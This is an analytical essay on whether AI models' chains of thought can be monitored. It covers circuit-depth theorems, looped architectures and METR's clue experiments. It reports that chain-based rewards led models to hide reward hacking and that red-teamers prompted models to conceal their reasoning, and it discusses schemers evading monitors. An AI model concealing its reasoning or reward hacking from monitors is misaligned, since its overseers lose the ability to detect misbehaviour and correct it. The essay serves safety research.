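*Ceiling of a Task*, from September 2026, gives the most precise account of when a model can succeed without its chain of thought. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can reach on random inputs. A transformer may not need a chain if the ceiling is 100%, but if the ceiling is no better than guessing, any accuracy above chance depends on the chain.

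Assuming, as is usual, that TC0 and NC1 differ, a shallow circuit tracking a sequence of even shuffles of five objects can be right at most about 1.7% of the time. This is no better than guessing among the 60 possible results. If all 120 shuffles are allowed, the circuit can do twice as well as guessing, because it can work out whether the number of swaps is odd or even and rule out half the answers. It can reach 100% accuracy on tasks that only require adding up moves around a circle of 60 positions.

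By the necessity theorem, replacing a model's chain of thought with anything that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler or a restatement of the question, lowers accuracy to at most the best that a constant-depth computation can achieve. This is because producing the replacement and then answering takes a fixed number of constant-depth computations. Run in sequence, these form another constant-depth computation, so they can't exceed that accuracy.

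The theorem strengthens the safety argument because it makes no assumption about training. No training method, whether found by a careless developer or a scheming model, can let a fixed transformer perform a computation beyond the theorem's limit without writing out intermediate steps. The theorem also covers typical inputs, whereas most of the older results concern only worst-case inputs. The answer comes from one more forward pass after the chain of thought ends, so the model can't put off the serial work until then.

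Nobody knows the accuracy ceiling of any task that safety researchers worry about. If a simple rule gets a sabotage task right nine times out of ten, the task's ceiling is at least 90%, and the theorem offers hardly any protection.

The limit also applies only to long enough inputs. In experiments by He and colleagues, networks with two, four and eight layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 shuffles in one pass. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number. If that trend continued, which is far from certain, a network with 80 layers would track more than 8,000.

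Trained networks may also perform well below the ceiling. On one set of moves with a ceiling of 100%, networks without a chain of thought got only a quarter of the answers right at a length of 128. So a model's failure without its chain of thought doesn't show that the task is serial.

The results on real benchmarks need the same caution. Replacing the chains of thought of four open models with filler lowered their scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points. They still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME fell by 82 points. He and colleagues interpret the remaining accuracy as the share of problems that the models solve without serial computation. That share describes these particular models and doesn't show how much a better model could do without a chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra's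 scores without one suggest that a better model could do a lot more.

The guarantee also depends on the architecture. It extends to models that take a fixed number of hidden steps, but not to models whose chain of hidden steps grows with the text. Korbak and colleagues wrote that information can move from later layers to earlier ones only through the chain of thought, but *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that this need not be true of looped models whose loops share a cache.

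### What the words mean

Even in an ordinary transformer, the architecture guarantees only that results pass through tokens, not that those tokens have their usual meaning. For example, "transfer the file" might not refer to transferring a file.

The words in a model's chain of thought get their meaning from its training on human text. To predict what people write, a model has to use words more or less as people do, and it keeps doing so when it starts to reason in text. Researchers call this tendency a natural language prior. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that reasoning training rewards a chain for leading to the right answer, whether or not anyone can follow it. So far, reasoning training has shaped chains less than training on human text has, but that could change if developers scale it up a lot.

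Korbak and colleagues also worry that a model may learn to leave things out of its chain of thought if developers directly reward chains that look harmless.

Google measured this effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The run rewarded the model partly based on its chain of thought, and Google tracked how often the model exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. According to the Gemini 4 safety card, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the share of hacks that the chain didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions became more common, while words about hacking became rarer. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

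Training can also make chains of thought easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage needs no labeled examples, and it doesn't use a monitor, which the model could learn to fool. In tests on three models whose chains earlier training had made less informative, monitoring improved in every case.

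None of these experiments needed a change in architecture to make the text more or less revealing. The fourth premise therefore depends on how developers train their models, and a low serial depth does nothing to ensure that it holds.

Some researchers think readers already trust chains of thought too much. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model, although the chains often diverge from how the model reached its decision. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a common test for this divergence wrongly treats omissions as misreporting. The test adds a hint to the question and counts a chain as unfaithful if the hint influenced the answer but the chain doesn't mention it. Many of these chains were faithful by other measures, including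 more than half in some models.

That is a fair defence of chains as explanations, but it helps a monitor less, because the omitted detail may be the one that matters. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility (whether a reader can follow the chain) separately from coverage (whether the chain contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

### Tests on tasks that need a chain

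Most demonstrations of unfaithful chains of thought use hints simple enough for a model to process in a single pass. They therefore provide little evidence about the depth argument, which implies that a model must write out its reasoning only when a problem is too hard to solve in one pass.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested harder tasks in 2025. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* summarizes their finding that once a task is difficult enough, the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation and the model has to reveal its reasoning. They also used reinforcement learning to try to produce unfaithful chains. They prompted their models to think in a marked section of ordinary output, so the results may not carry over exactly to models trained to reason.

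METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports a similar test on the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. Each model received a mathematics problem that it had failed all ten times it had tried, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers that a model was very unlikely to guess, so a model that now answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

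The 131 clues varied in difficulty. Some gave the answer outright. In a harder one, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email, and one mentions that adding 4 to the brainteaser's solution gives the answer. METR counted a clue as needing a chain of thought if the model, when told to answer immediately, gave the clue's answer no more than 1% of the time.

METR examined 21,272 runs with clues of this kind. Only three were plausible cases of hidden reasoning, in which the model neither showed how it had worked out the clue nor mentioned using one, and METR thinks even those may be labelling errors. The models did much worse by a stricter standard. They often showed all the steps without saying that these came from a clue, and with easy clues they often showed nothing.

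Even so, a monitor usually detected when a model had used a clue. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem honestly. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. Professional red-teamers spent 119 hours on prompts meant to make the models hide their use of clues. They had some success with easy clues but none with hard ones. The monitor still caught the attempts because the chains of thought looked so odd.

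METR's results are good evidence that the natural language prior held in 2025 on tasks that needed a chain of thought. They are weaker evidence about a model with its own reasons to hide something. METR had to tell the models insistently to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more. It also tried to elicit hiding only through prompts, not through training. METR says the results don't show that the models were unable to conceal their reasoning.

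Whether a clue is easy or hard also depends on the model. Astra could work out in one forward pass a clue that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to work out in writing. It would then be an easy clue for Astra, and concealment was common with easy clues.

### Why newer chains reveal less

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, attributed this to greater intelligence, and Pachocki likewise wrote that monitorability was declining for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

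OpenAI's later research is consistent with both explanations. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without a chain if their base model predicts text more accurately, and also after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain. The paper's authors, who include Pachocki and Korbak, expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 5, 2026), draganover collected further evidence linking better text prediction to better reasoning without a chain, and asked every leading developer to publish its figures.

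The two explanations are hard to separate because extra depth is one way of making a model more capable. Raschka notes that a model that loops more may need fewer reasoning tokens, but so may a larger model without loops. A fair test would compare two equally capable models of different depth, but no outsider has such a pair.

If architecture is mainly responsible, developers can protect monitoring by choosing shallower designs. If capability is mainly responsible, a model can need its chain of thought for fewer and fewer tasks even under the same depth limit. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that its tests of unreleased models show several of the properties that make monitoring possible getting weaker.

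### How much safety the bound buys

Most of those who value the bound claim that it limits hidden misbehaviour, not that it makes it impossible. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a model under observation has to pursue any secret aim with much less intelligence than it can use openly, so it may be able to tilt a decision while giving plausible reasons, but not carry out a complex scheme. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* similarly hopes the bound would hinder the reasoning a schemer needs, such as working out that it should comply during training to avoid being changed, or how to act later without getting caught.

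This is useful in practice even if the limit is temporary. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. A post introducing *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes the aim as improving safety in the medium term, giving researchers more time to study capable models and letting them get more useful work from models they can't fully trust. The post says the method might not work for a superintelligence, even one that reasons in English.

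Others think buying time this way is a mistake. One reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* called coordination around such a brittle technique a fundamentally unsound basis for safety. Another was undecided but wondered whether people would see the risks more accurately without a chain of thought to reassure them. *Astra is hard to monitor* says it is very likely that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will be unable to do the job developers now give it.

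The risk of false reassurance is a good reason not to treat a readable chain of thought as proof of good intentions. It is a less convincing reason to stop reading chains of thought, because the developer would still be running the same model but would know less about it.

The supporters' case needs a step that the theorems can't prove. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on monitoring to call a model safe. The developer has to keep the chain of thought readable, test which dangerous things the model can do without one, and establish that the model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. This last requirement is much harder to meet for a model that solves most competition problems without a chain of thought than it was for the models of 2025.
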